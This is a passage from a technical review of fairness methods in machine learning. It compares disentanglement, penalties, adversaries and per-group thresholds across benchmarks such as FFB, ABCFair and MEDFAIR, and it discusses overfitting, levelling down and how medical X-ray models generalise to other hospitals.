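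The models still encoded most of the information about the two factors, but mixed them together. One encoder could represent combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in training, and its decoder reconstructed them correctly. This may be why a simple repair worked. Träuble and colleagues used 100 images labelled with both factors to fit a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the factors, then replaced the coordinates with its predictions. At $\sigma=0.2$, this reduced entanglement on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The linear repair fails for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the correlation is spread over more than two coordinates, but a nonlinear network can help in these cases.

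Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without labeling which one. This often gave perfect DCI scores even under strong correlation, and sometimes reduced unfairness to zero. Video of a robot arm can supply such pairs. They are hard to obtain for protected attributes, as Träuble and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can photograph the same person with only their sex or race changed.

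More recent methods drop the independence penalty. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead trains a model so that mixtures of codes from different images still decode to valid images. The model's DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 with uncorrelated factors and about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs, a drop smaller than the variation between seeds. But this score also covers all factors, so it could hide entanglement within the correlated pairs.

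### FFVAE's trade-off curves

The impossibility theorem does not apply to the attributes for which FFVAE has labels during training. Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE in 2019 on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. They trained the encoder with shape and size as attributes, deleted the relevant coordinates, and trained a classifier to predict position from the remaining ones. For each method, they varied the settings and plotted the models that no other model beat on both accuracy and demographic parity.

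With shape as the attribute, FFVAE removed almost all of the parity gap with very little loss of accuracy. Autoencoders that lacked either the attribute labels or the independence penalty narrowed the gap by no more than about 5 points. The labels also helped separate shape from the remaining coordinates. As Creager and colleagues increased the weight on predicting the attributes, a new classifier became less accurate at recovering shape from those coordinates.

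Results on real data were less clear. On Communities and Crime, a table of statistics for 1,994 US neighbourhoods, FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other autoencoders at a given parity gap, though not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, where the task was to detect heavy makeup, neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was better overall. FFVAE was more accurate at every level of the gap for men without glasses, but none of its solutions had a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

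In the CelebA experiments, classifiers trained on the means of the encoder's distributions were more accurate than those trained on random draws, but had much larger parity gaps. The independence penalty applies to the draws, not the means. This fits the 2018 study, where stronger penalties usually made the draws less dependent on one another but the means more dependent. Using the means to gain accuracy may therefore reduce fairness.

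Trade-off curves are optimistic because they show the best models from a search. To find those models, a developer needs attribute labels for both the training data and the evaluation data.

### CAD-VAE against FFVAE and FADES

The most recent comparison comes from Ma and colleagues, who published CAD-VAE in March 2026. They tested seven disentanglement methods with the same type of encoder and tuned each one for equalized odds. The classifiers predicted smiling on CelebA, age over 35 on another set of faces called UTKFace, and the species of dogs and cats. The bias attribute was gender for the faces and fur colour for the animals. In the coloured digits, 70% or 95% of the training images had their digit's usual colour. Each cell gives the accuracy, the equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap, both gaps in points:

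| Data | FFVAE | FADES | CAD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.2% / 7.6 / 7.2 | 91.8% / 3.4 / 13.5 | 93.9% / 2.1 / 6.5 |
| UTKFace | 76.6% / 26.9 / 20.1 | 81.2% / 5.9 / 13.9 | 82.8% / 4.5 / 13.7 |
| Dogs and cats | 72.9% / 5.9 / 11.0 | 76.9% / 5.8 / 8.6 | 78.1% / 4.8 / 6.9 |
| Digits, 70% bias | 95.2% / 8.1 / 9.2 | 97.3% / 9.4 / 16.0 | 98.4% / 7.6 / 10.8 |
| Digits, 95% bias | 74.4% / 19.0 / 21.3 | 78.2% / 17.4 / 20.1 | 86.7% / 14.1 / 16.7 |

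CAD-VAE had the highest accuracy and the smallest equalized odds gap of the seven methods on every dataset. It had the smallest demographic parity gap only at 95% colour bias.

Its task code for the digits was almost certainly not independent of colour in the training data. With ten digits and 95% bias, a classifier using an independent code could label at most 15% of the training images correctly, and this one labelled 86.7% of new images correctly. The dependence is harmless if it comes only from the digit's shape.

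None of these rows includes standard training, so the table ranks disentanglement methods against one another but cannot show how much any of them reduces accuracy. A network trained only for accuracy might have reached 94% on CelebA, or 97%, and the drop in accuracy from using CAD-VAE would be quite different in the two cases.

Another experiment in the paper includes such a baseline, though on a fixed encoder. Ma and colleagues placed CAD-VAE on top of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and tested it on FACET, a fairness benchmark of photographs. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's representation was 65.5% accurate on average and 1.2% for the worst group. With CAD-VAE, the figures were 70.5% and 70.0%. CAD-VAE also adds trainable layers between CLIP and the classifier, so the gain in average accuracy may not come from debiasing.

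The 2025 preprint by Ma and colleagues has a similar comparison on CelebA, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It reports an accuracy of 91.8% and a parity gap of 83.7 points for the linear classifier, and 92.1% and 13.3 points for CAD-VAE. Each model is wrong on about 8% of photographs, so on a yes-or-no task they can disagree on at most about 16%. For their parity gaps to differ by 70 points, one sex would have to make up less than a quarter of the test photographs, and CelebA is not nearly that unbalanced.

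The main results also changed between the preprint and the published version. CAD-VAE's accuracy on CelebA rose from 92.3% to 93.9% and its parity gap fell from 11.2 to 6.5 points, while every figure for the six other methods stayed the same. On UTKFace, one of them was slightly more accurate than CAD-VAE in the preprint. Some of CAD-VAE's published lead may therefore reflect extra work on that method alone.

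Smiling is a fairly easy target because it is only loosely related to gender. When the preprint used attractiveness instead, the equalized odds gap was 26.8 points for CAD-VAE, 30.8 for FADES and 35.9 for FFVAE, with accuracies between 75% and 77%. An outside comparison, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), found mixed results for FFVAE and found that FADES performed about as well as the paper's own adversarial method.

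## Benchmarks that run the methods side by side

Data preparation alone can change a classifier's accuracy by more than debiasing does. Han and colleagues found that published accuracies on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB, ICLR 2024) therefore trains every method on data prepared in the same way.

FFB comprises 45,079 training runs and covers 14 datasets of personal records and face photographs, with a further test on online comments. Han and colleagues compared methods developed by others: standard training, smoothed-gap penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC, LAFTR and an adversary on the classifier's output. They tried 10 to 15 values of the weight $\lambda$ for most methods and kept the optimiser and training schedule the same throughout.

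### Datasets without a stable bias

If standard training already treats two groups alike, the data cannot show whether a debiasing method works. Han and colleagues therefore ran standard training ten times on each dataset, with different random seeds and splits of the data. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign:

| Task and attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
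|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, sex (CelebA) | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 3.2 |
| Income, sex (Adult) | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| Income, sex (Folktables) | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |
| Credit risk, sex (German Credit) | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| Employment, sex (Folktables) | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 |
| Moving house, sex (Folktables) | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

Han and colleagues advise against six of the 14 datasets: German Credit, a bank marketing dataset, a second census dataset, and the Folktables tasks on employment, health insurance and moving house. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and its gap varied so much that a lucky split could be mistaken for successful debiasing.

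The advice suits demographic parity better than equalized odds. On the employment task, the demographic parity gap was close to zero, but the equalized odds gap was nearly 11 points and hardly varied between runs. A method that targets equalized odds would have a stable bias to remove there. Han and colleagues say the choice of measure should depend on the application.

### Adversaries and penalties in FFB

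Han and colleagues compared methods across datasets by dividing each model's accuracy and fairness gap by those of standard training and plotting the results. For the penalties, a larger $\lambda$ generally gave a smaller gap and lower accuracy, so a developer can adjust $\lambda$ to choose a trade-off. Judging from the plots rather than a single score, HSIC had the best trade-off overall. It did particularly well on tables of personal records, but on images it was less accurate and less fair than the other methods.

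The adversary on the output gave scattered results instead of such a curve, and raising $\lambda$ did not reliably narrow the gap. A developer who uses this method has to train many models and measure each one.

LAFTR also trains against an adversary, yet its fairness measures were the most stable of all the methods during training, so an adversary does not always make training erratic. LAFTR differs from the other method in several ways, including the adversary's input and loss and a term for reconstructing the data, and FFB did not test which of these matters. Both methods used the Adam optimiser, which other researchers have linked to unstable adversarial training, so different settings might have reduced the scatter.

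For most methods on tabular and image data, the fairness gap varied more between runs than accuracy did. The gap varied less when training continued until the learning rate had fallen below 0.00001. Neither accuracy nor fairness changed consistently as network size increased from 11.6 million to 126.9 million weights.

The experiment on toxic comments is harder to interpret. Changing $\lambda$ had no clear effect on the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, but it did affect the ratio of those rates. The paper is also inconsistent about whether accuracy or fairness was less stable on this dataset.

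### The accuracy lost to parity

Liu and colleagues reported more exact figures in December 2025, using several of the same datasets and similar training settings. The table compares standard training and training with a smoothed-gap penalty, using sex as the protected attribute. They chose the penalty's weight by cross-validation and ran each method ten times.

| Task | Accuracy (%), standard → penalty | Demographic parity gap (points), standard → penalty |
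|---|---|---|
| Income (Folktables) | 82.0 ± 0.3 → 81.3 ± 0.2 | 10.3 ± 4.7 → 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| Commuting time (Folktables) | 66.2 ± 1.0 → 65.4 ± 0.3 | 8.3 ± 2.7 → 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.9 ± 0.7 → 64.2 ± 1.6 | 13.2 ± 3.3 → 5.8 ± 0.3 |
| Income (Adult) | 85.6 ± 0.3 → 82.4 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 0.9 → 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| Attractiveness (CelebA) | 78.1 ± 0.5 → 62.4 ± 4.8 | 51.7 ± 1.0 → 0.5 ± 0.3 |

Reaching near-parity lowered accuracy by less than one point on the two Folktables tasks, about three on Adult and almost 16 on CelebA. On CelebA, the penalty also made accuracy vary ten times as much between runs. A developer who tolerates a larger gap between groups would normally lose less accuracy.

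Liu and colleagues tested five penalties on CelebA, and each lost 13 to 16 points. The differences between them were smaller than the typical variation between runs, so these results neither confirm nor refute FFB's finding that HSIC is weaker on images.

On Adult, four of the methods that improved demographic parity also worsened equal opportunity. The difference in true positive rates between men and women rose from 8.4 points under standard training to 20.2 with the smoothed-gap penalty, and to between 12 and 19 with MMD, HSIC and the prejudice remover. The Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser, which the paper itself proposes, reduced the gap in true positive rates to 2.3 points and the gap in acceptance rates to 2.4.

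A classifier can have no gap in acceptance rate or true positive rate and still fail equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the high earners in each group and gives 20% of each group a positive prediction. It then wrongly labels 2% of low-earning men and 15% of low-earning women as high earners.

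### An adversary that removed almost nothing

Liu and colleagues also tested an adversary on Adult. In that test, the demographic parity gap was 16.3 ± 7.5 points with the adversary, 16.5 with standard training and 2.1 ± 0.9 with their own regulariser. The adversary barely reduced the gap on average, and it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6%.

This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because a baseline that debiases no better than standard training may have had the wrong settings. Other researchers had used adversarial training to reduce the gap on Adult to about 3 points.

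Liu and colleagues also searched more settings for their own regulariser than for the adversary. They list ten weights for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5, and fifteen for the regulariser, from 0.000001 to 150. For the regulariser, they also tuned a second weight that discourages large network weights. Authors know their own method best and have more reason to keep adjusting it until it works than to do the same for a competing method.

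The regulariser's own results are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give a kernel width of 10 as an example of what they used in their main experiments. But when they varied only the width, a width of 10 gave a demographic parity gap of 20.3 points, larger than under standard training. They also report that the model accepted the less favoured group 97.8% as often as the other. With a gap of 2.4 points, that would require the higher acceptance rate to be about 108%. These figures cannot all describe the same models, so the advantage of 2.1 points over 16.3 needs independent confirmation.

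### Constrained algorithms on Folktables

Kliachkin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared constrained algorithms that other researchers had proposed but not implemented. They chose each algorithm's settings by grid search on validation data. The table shows test results for predicting income in Oklahoma, with race as the protected attribute. The score for unequal acceptance is proportional to the demographic parity gap.

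| Method | Unequal acceptance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 20.9% ± 1.9 |
| Penalty on accuracy differences | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 21.1% ± 1.9 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 ± 0.018 | 21.2% ± 2.0 |
| Stochastic ghost | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 23.9% ± 2.0 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 22.3% ± 1.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian without smoothing | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 24.4% ± 0.7 |

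The augmented Lagrangian without smoothing reduced unequal acceptance by 41% but made 3.5 more errors per 100 people. The smoothed version's reduction was smaller but consistent between runs. The ghost method's average improvement was half its standard deviation, so with ten runs it could be due to chance.

Since these algorithms constrain losses, the modest reductions do not show how well a constraint on acceptance rates would work.

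In a second experiment, on income and marital status in Virginia, the constrained algorithms performed about as well as a penalty with a carefully chosen fixed weight. The constrained algorithms, especially the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, were less sensitive to their settings. The penalty also kept all five groups within the limit on the training data, but on the test data the divorced group eventually exceeded it. Kliachkin and colleagues did not test any adversarial method.

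### Labels with less bias

All these comparisons measure accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested debiasing methods on a dataset of 856 school students, each with two labels. One label records whether human participants, who saw some of the student's details, expected the student to succeed, and the other records whether the student did.

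The researchers trained classifiers on the participants' guesses and tested them against both the guesses and the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a conventional benchmark would have ranked the methods badly.

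This result, based on real people's judgements, supports Wick and colleagues' simulation. But the dataset is small, the experiment used only five random seeds, and the actual results may contain some bias. Participants' guesses are also unusually subjective training labels, so the improvement may be smaller with more objective labels.

For a larger test, Defrance and colleagues used the Folktables health insurance task, with 1.1 million records, to compare ten methods that act before, during or after training. They tried each method at a range of strengths and reported its best result within a chosen limit on unfairness.

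With two groups, most methods that act during training met the limits with almost no loss of AUC. Standard training had an AUC of 81.2%, and several penalties matched it. But FFB advises against using this task because it has little bias to remove, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases. LAFTR had an AUC of 80.8% when each group's average score could differ from the overall average by up to 3%, but 65.4% when the limit was 1%.

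The ranking also depended on whether the researchers evaluated scores or final decisions. A method that sets separate thresholds for each group had an AUC of about 69% on its scores, but its decisions were 78.8% accurate, the same as with standard training. Defrance and colleagues explain that the method adjusts decisions, not scores. They explain the reductions approach's low AUC of about 70% in the same way, but that cannot be the whole reason, because its decisions were only 72.3% accurate.

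A version of the fairret penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence lost no AUC at any of the limits. ABCFair was written by the same three researchers who had developed fairret.

### Separate thresholds for each group

According to Defrance and colleagues, Cruz and Hardt (2024) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that no method applied before or during training achieves a better trade-off than applying a separate threshold for each group to the best unconstrained models. Their experiments supported this for most such models.

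An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model gives the correct probability of being qualified for every applicant, and demographic parity requires it to accept 40 of the 100 applicants in each group. The most accurate choice is to accept the 40 applicants in each group with the highest probabilities, which can be done by setting a separate threshold for each group. A method that changes training can at best match this accuracy. Real models only estimate these probabilities, so experiments are needed to test how far the argument holds in practice.

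The main objection to separate thresholds is that they require each person's protected attribute at the time of the decision. Defrance and colleagues note that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. It can also be illegal, as in US hiring. A network trained with a penalty doesn't need the attribute at that point, although Lohaus and colleagues found that it may make a similar adjustment internally.

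Cruz and Hardt's result therefore matters most to developers who know the attribute and may use it. They have little reason to use a complicated training method that cannot beat separate thresholds. For other developers, the thresholds show how much accuracy would be possible if they could use the attribute.

A benchmark from July 2026 reached a similar conclusion in a narrower setting. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on synthetic records that satisfy *differential privacy*, which means that no single person's data can have much influence on them. They used logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree model, with 20 random seeds. To combine usefulness and fairness, they calculated

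$$S = \sqrt{\tfrac12(1-U)^2 + \tfrac12 m^2}$$

where $U$ is accuracy or the F1 score and $m$ is the gap in acceptance rates or true positive rates. Lower scores are better. A model with 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap scores 0.158, and one with 78% accuracy and a 2-point gap scores 0.156, so the formula treats them as almost equal. A developer who cares more about accuracy might well prefer the first.

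By this measure, adjusting the outputs after training beat the methods that act during training in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons. The output methods had the advantage of using real records for their adjustments, while the others had only synthetic ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with private synthetic records for the adjustments and reached the same conclusion.

The only training-time methods they tested were two versions of the reductions approach, so the result does not extend to adversaries or to penalties on neural networks. The benefits also depended on the fairness measure. Across all the methods, debiasing narrowed the average gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points but widened the difference in accuracy between groups by 2.0 points.

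### Variation between runs

The comparisons differ in how much tuning each method received and how many runs stand behind each average:

| Comparison | Authors' own methods tested | Tuning | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (FFB) | none | 10 to 15 weights for most methods | 10 for standard training |
| Defrance and colleagues | fairret penalties | best strength within each limit | 5 |
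| Liu and colleagues | Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser | cross-validation, with a wider search for their own method | 10 |
| Kliachkin and colleagues | none | grid search on validation data | 10 |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | none | mostly default settings | 20 |

A single training run can give a result far from the average. If the adversary's results on Adult followed a normal distribution, about one run in six would have a gap below 9 points and one in six would have a gap above 24. The best of ten runs would typically have a gap of about 5 points. A paper that reported only its best run could make the method look successful even though it looks useless on average.

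A developer can also use this variation by training several models and keeping the one with the smallest gap on validation data. This multiplies the compute needed for training and requires attribute labels for the validation data. The chosen model also needs to be tested on new data, because the smallest of several measured gaps is partly due to luck.

The number after the ± sign can be a standard error or a standard deviation. For LAFTR's AUC of 65.4%, Defrance and colleagues report a standard error of 3.6, which describes the uncertainty of the average over five runs. The standard deviation across those runs is $3.6\times\sqrt5$, or about 8 points. Comparing 3.6 with the standard deviations in other papers would therefore underestimate how much LAFTR varied.

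Angelozzi and Arcolezi omitted some methods' confidence intervals from their plots because the intervals were so wide that they obscured everything else. One of these methods, which learns a fair representation before training, occasionally removed one of the two labels altogether on COMPAS, so no classifier could be trained.

### Methods and groups left out

None of these five comparisons includes a disentangled method such as FFVAE, FADES or CAD-VAE, so they cannot show whether splitting the representation reduces accuracy more or less than an adversary or a penalty does. They also leave out Group DRO, and none trains an attacker on the finished representation.

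Figures from separate papers are a poor substitute for a side-by-side benchmark. In recognising smiles in CelebA, standard training in FFB had an accuracy of 90.0% and a demographic parity gap of 14.1 points between the sexes, while CAD-VAE reports 93.9% and 6.5 points. The improvements may not be due to disentanglement, because FFB reduced the photographs to 48 by 48 pixels and used a different network, and its accuracy under standard training varied by 3.4 points between runs.

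Most of the experiments also compare only two groups at a time, which can hide large differences within each group. On the health insurance task, Defrance and colleagues measured how far each group's average score was from the overall average. Under standard training, the largest deviation was 4.6% with two groups, but 48% when they combined several attributes to form smaller groups.

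## Tests on unseen data, new hospitals and hiring decisions

Benchmarks usually split one dataset at random, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A deployed classifier is used on new people, with scanners from other hospitals and untested instructions. Researchers who tested debiased models under such conditions found that the gaps between groups that training had closed often reopened.

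### Penalties that work only on the training data

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained face recognition networks on 9,177 celebrities from CelebA and tested them on 1,000 others. Standard training gave higher accuracy for men than for women, so they penalised the difference between the two groups' average losses:

| Training | Training photographs (men / women) | New people (men / women) |
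|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.7% / 94.7% | 93.2% / 88.6% |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 79.7% / 80.2% | 93.4% / 89.1% |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 32.8% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 86.9% |
| 30% of men's photographs mislabelled | 73.6% / 89.8% | 92.4% / 89.4% |

The columns measure different tasks. On the training photographs the network names the person, while on new people it only has to find another photograph of the same face. The lighter penalty removed the gap on the first task but only narrowed it from 4.6 points to 4.3 on the second. Deliberately giving 30% of the men's photographs another man's name narrowed the second gap more, to 3.0 points.

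Another method trains the network to separate women's faces more widely. On new photographs of the celebrities used in training, it reduced a larger network's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of new people, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1. If the researchers had split the photographs at random, with the same people in both the training and test sets, the method would have appeared to work.

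The other task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Under standard training, the average difference in AUC between men and women was 0.2 points on the training images and 4.7 on the test images. With an equalized odds penalty, the figures were 0.2 and 8.7. A penalty on the difference in losses did better, with 0.3 and 2.8.

But the test set held only 234 images. An AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 5 points if 25 of 120 patients have the condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On a validation set of about 44,700 images, the gap was 0.7 points with standard training and between 0.5 and 1.1 points with the penalties. The penalties therefore helped little, and there is only weak evidence that they did harm.

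Cherepanova and colleagues also computed the penalties on held-out images, but the test gaps were again no smaller than under standard training. The held-out images were no longer unseen once the network trained on penalties computed from them.

A penalty for one attribute can also harm groups defined by another. The method that separated women's faces lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on Asian faces, where the network was already least accurate, and by 2.6 on Indian faces, where it was most accurate.

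### Why near-perfect training accuracy leaves nothing to constrain

A network that classifies every training example correctly has no equalized odds gap on those examples, and it also meets limits on differences in accuracy or loss between groups. The fairness penalty is then close to zero and has almost no effect on training, even if the network will misclassify 5% of one group and 15% of the other on new data.

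Demographic parity is an exception when base rates differ, because the penalty then still has an effect on data that the network has memorised.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, express the problem by splitting each group's expected error on new data into three parts. For group $G$, let $N_G$ be the error from noisy labels, $B_G$ the systematic error that remains on average over many training samples, and $V_G$ the error that comes from having one particular sample. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

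$$\big|\,(N_0 + B_0 + V_0) - (N_1 + B_1 + V_1)\,\big|$$

In a small model, the first two parts dominate, and they also appear as errors on the training data, where a constraint can reduce them. In a large image network, Zietlow and colleagues treat both parts as zero, because each image has only one recorded label and the network can fit every label. The remaining part, $|V_0 - V_1|$, can't be seen in the training data.

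Assuming that $B_G$ is zero is too strong when the data contain a shortcut. Networks trained on different samples of CelebA would all tend to mistake blond men for dark-haired ones, so the error is systematic. But this error also disappears on the training data once the network memorises the few blond men, so the conclusion about constraints still holds.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network in the standard way, froze the encoder, and trained a new last layer with a fairness penalty on a small balanced dataset. For classifying hair colour in CelebA, the balanced dataset contained 1,569 photographs for each combination of hair colour and sex.

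Retraining only a network's last layer can work only if standard training has already produced a usable encoder. To test this, researchers cut the hair out of CelebA photographs and placed it on a grey background. The original network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary photographs was 26.8%. After its last layer was retrained on 428 of the hair images, worst-group accuracy on the remaining hair images was 86.3%. The encoder did represent hair colour, but the original last layer had also relied on other features.

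The next table gives averages over 20 runs. The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the two differences in rates, in points.

| Method | Weighted test accuracy | Equalized odds gap, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole network | 91.4% | 0.0 → 49.9 |
| New last layer | 91.3% | 30.8 → 32.7 |
| New last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 10.0 → 20.7 |
| New last layer, penalty | 90.1% | 17.7 → 15.3 |
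| New last layer, balanced data and penalty | 89.2% | 3.1 → 10.7 |

The constraint in the first row had no effect in practice. The network fitted the training data perfectly but had a gap of 50 points on new photographs. The full method reduced this gap to 10.7 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. When Mao and colleagues predicted age on UTKFace instead, the gap fell from 14.1 points to 2.6 and accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%.

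They attribute the improvement to the small number of weights in the last layer, which leaves less room for overfitting. Their additional tests suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Retraining other blocks of the network on the balanced data, with the penalty, also solved the problem, and the first block usually gave better results than the others. The data may matter as much, because some of the photographs used for retraining were new to the encoder. The classifier therefore still made errors on them, which gave the penalty something to reduce. The table does not include a test of the penalty on the whole network with the same balanced data, which would separate these explanations.

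Overfitting can also affect thresholds chosen after training. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) fitted separate thresholds for each group on the training data of eight evaluations, from credit to education. The thresholds reduced the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 points. The other five results reversed when Narla either fitted the thresholds on held-out data or excluded very small groups. The thresholds widened the gap in three of the four cases where it was originally below 5 points.

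### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the better-served group gets worse while the other gains nothing, which is called *levelling down*. Cherepanova and colleagues found this when they trained an adversarial network on top of a face recognition encoder to hide gender. Altering the men's representations cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. When they altered the women's representations instead, the gap widened to 8.4 points.

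Zietlow and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing methods, including an adversary, fairness penalties and oversampling. They predicted 13 attributes in CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute, and compared each method with the same network trained without debiasing. The methods improved the usual fairness measures, but all of them lowered accuracy for both groups, including the worse-served one. Reporting only overall accuracy and the gap between groups would have made this look like an ordinary trade-off.

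Their alternative was to add training data by using an image generator to blend several faces with the same label into new ones. They generated more for whichever group did worst on held-out data. In a test with 10,000 original photographs, where the groups were men and women, worst-group accuracy averaged over 32 labels rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in true positive rates also rose, from 23.2 points to 25.0, so fairness would have appeared to worsen by the usual measure despite this improvement.

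The gain was much larger in a test with 160,000 photographs and groups defined by both label and sex. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a separate test on 13 labels, a standard set of changes to the training photographs, such as random rotations and colour shifts, raised worst-group accuracy by 1.0 points, compared with 0.5 for the generated faces.

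Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why developers end up with levelling down without choosing it. Most group criteria require equal rates but leave the level open, and developers then take the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Suppose that a screening test finds 90 of 100 ill patients in one group and 70 of 100 in the other, and that equal opportunity requires these numbers to match:

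| Change | Ill patients found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the second group to 90 | 20 more | 60 more | 40 more |
| Lower the first group to 70 | 20 fewer | 10 fewer | 10 more |

Accuracy weights a missed illness and a false alarm equally, so choosing by accuracy leads to the second change, which helps no ill patient in either group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a developer who accepts this must justify treating equality as valuable even when it benefits nobody, and that people in the field rarely do so. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. In the example, a minimum of 85% would require better detection in the second group and no change in the first.

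### Ten medical datasets

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) accept the objection to levelling down in diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient does not disadvantage another. They consider the gap between groups more important when resources are limited, as when a hospital allocates intensive care beds. Their benchmark therefore measures the AUC gap between groups, the worst group's AUC and the overall AUC.

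Zong and colleagues also compared method families that the benchmarks in the previous section tested separately. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of X-rays, scans, and eye and skin photographs. Besides standard training, they tested ten methods, including three adversarial ones (LAFTR, conditional alignment and *Learning Not to Learn*), two disentanglement methods (EnD and one that makes the two codes orthogonal), Group DRO and resampling. They ranked the methods separately for each dataset and attribute, then tested whether the differences in average rank were statistically significant.

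No method was significantly better than standard training on any of the three measures. The result was the same when models were moved between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of chest X-rays, or between two sets of brain scans. Some methods that ranked above standard training on data from the original source ranked below it on the new data.

The methods may still have an effect, since these tests could easily miss a moderate benefit or one limited to a single kind of bias. With 11 methods compared on 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, average ranks have to differ by more than three places to count as significant. The transfer tests have fewer combinations and need an even larger difference. Four of the ten datasets also hold fewer than 500 images or scans. Zong and colleagues suggest that the result arises because medical data mix label errors, unequal group sizes and misleading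 correlations, while each method targets only one of these.

Choosing among trained models made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues narrowed the standard models to those where no alternative did better for one group without doing worse for another, then picked the one with the highest worst-group AUC. This gave significantly better worst-group results than picking the model with the highest overall AUC, without significantly lowering overall AUC. The method requires attribute labels for the validation data but no change to training.

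### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2024) reports a larger transfer test, using X-ray collections from six sources. The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods included Group DRO and two versions of gradient reversal, one of which also uses the diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups.

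At the original hospital, the rate of missed heart enlargement under standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best models trained with Group DRO or gradient reversal closed this gap with a similar AUC. This result looks more favourable than MEDFAIR's, but the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold and plotted the best models from a large search, while Zong and colleagues compared average ranks across datasets.

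Fairer models were worse in ways that AUC did not measure. When recognising healthy X-rays, they had lower precision and F1 scores. Their calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities matched true frequencies, also differed more between groups. For age, the correlation between the fairness gap and this calibration gap was −0.85.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. When the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.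 The correlation was negative for 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and below 0.5 for another three.

A gap can appear at a new hospital because the change of data affects one group more than the other:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men}$$

In one case, they moved a standard model in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. A fairness constraint at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to reduce.

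Radiology models often perform worse at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell by up to 24% on external data. The review concerns accuracy, but a loss this large would create a wide gap between groups if it fell mainly on one of them.

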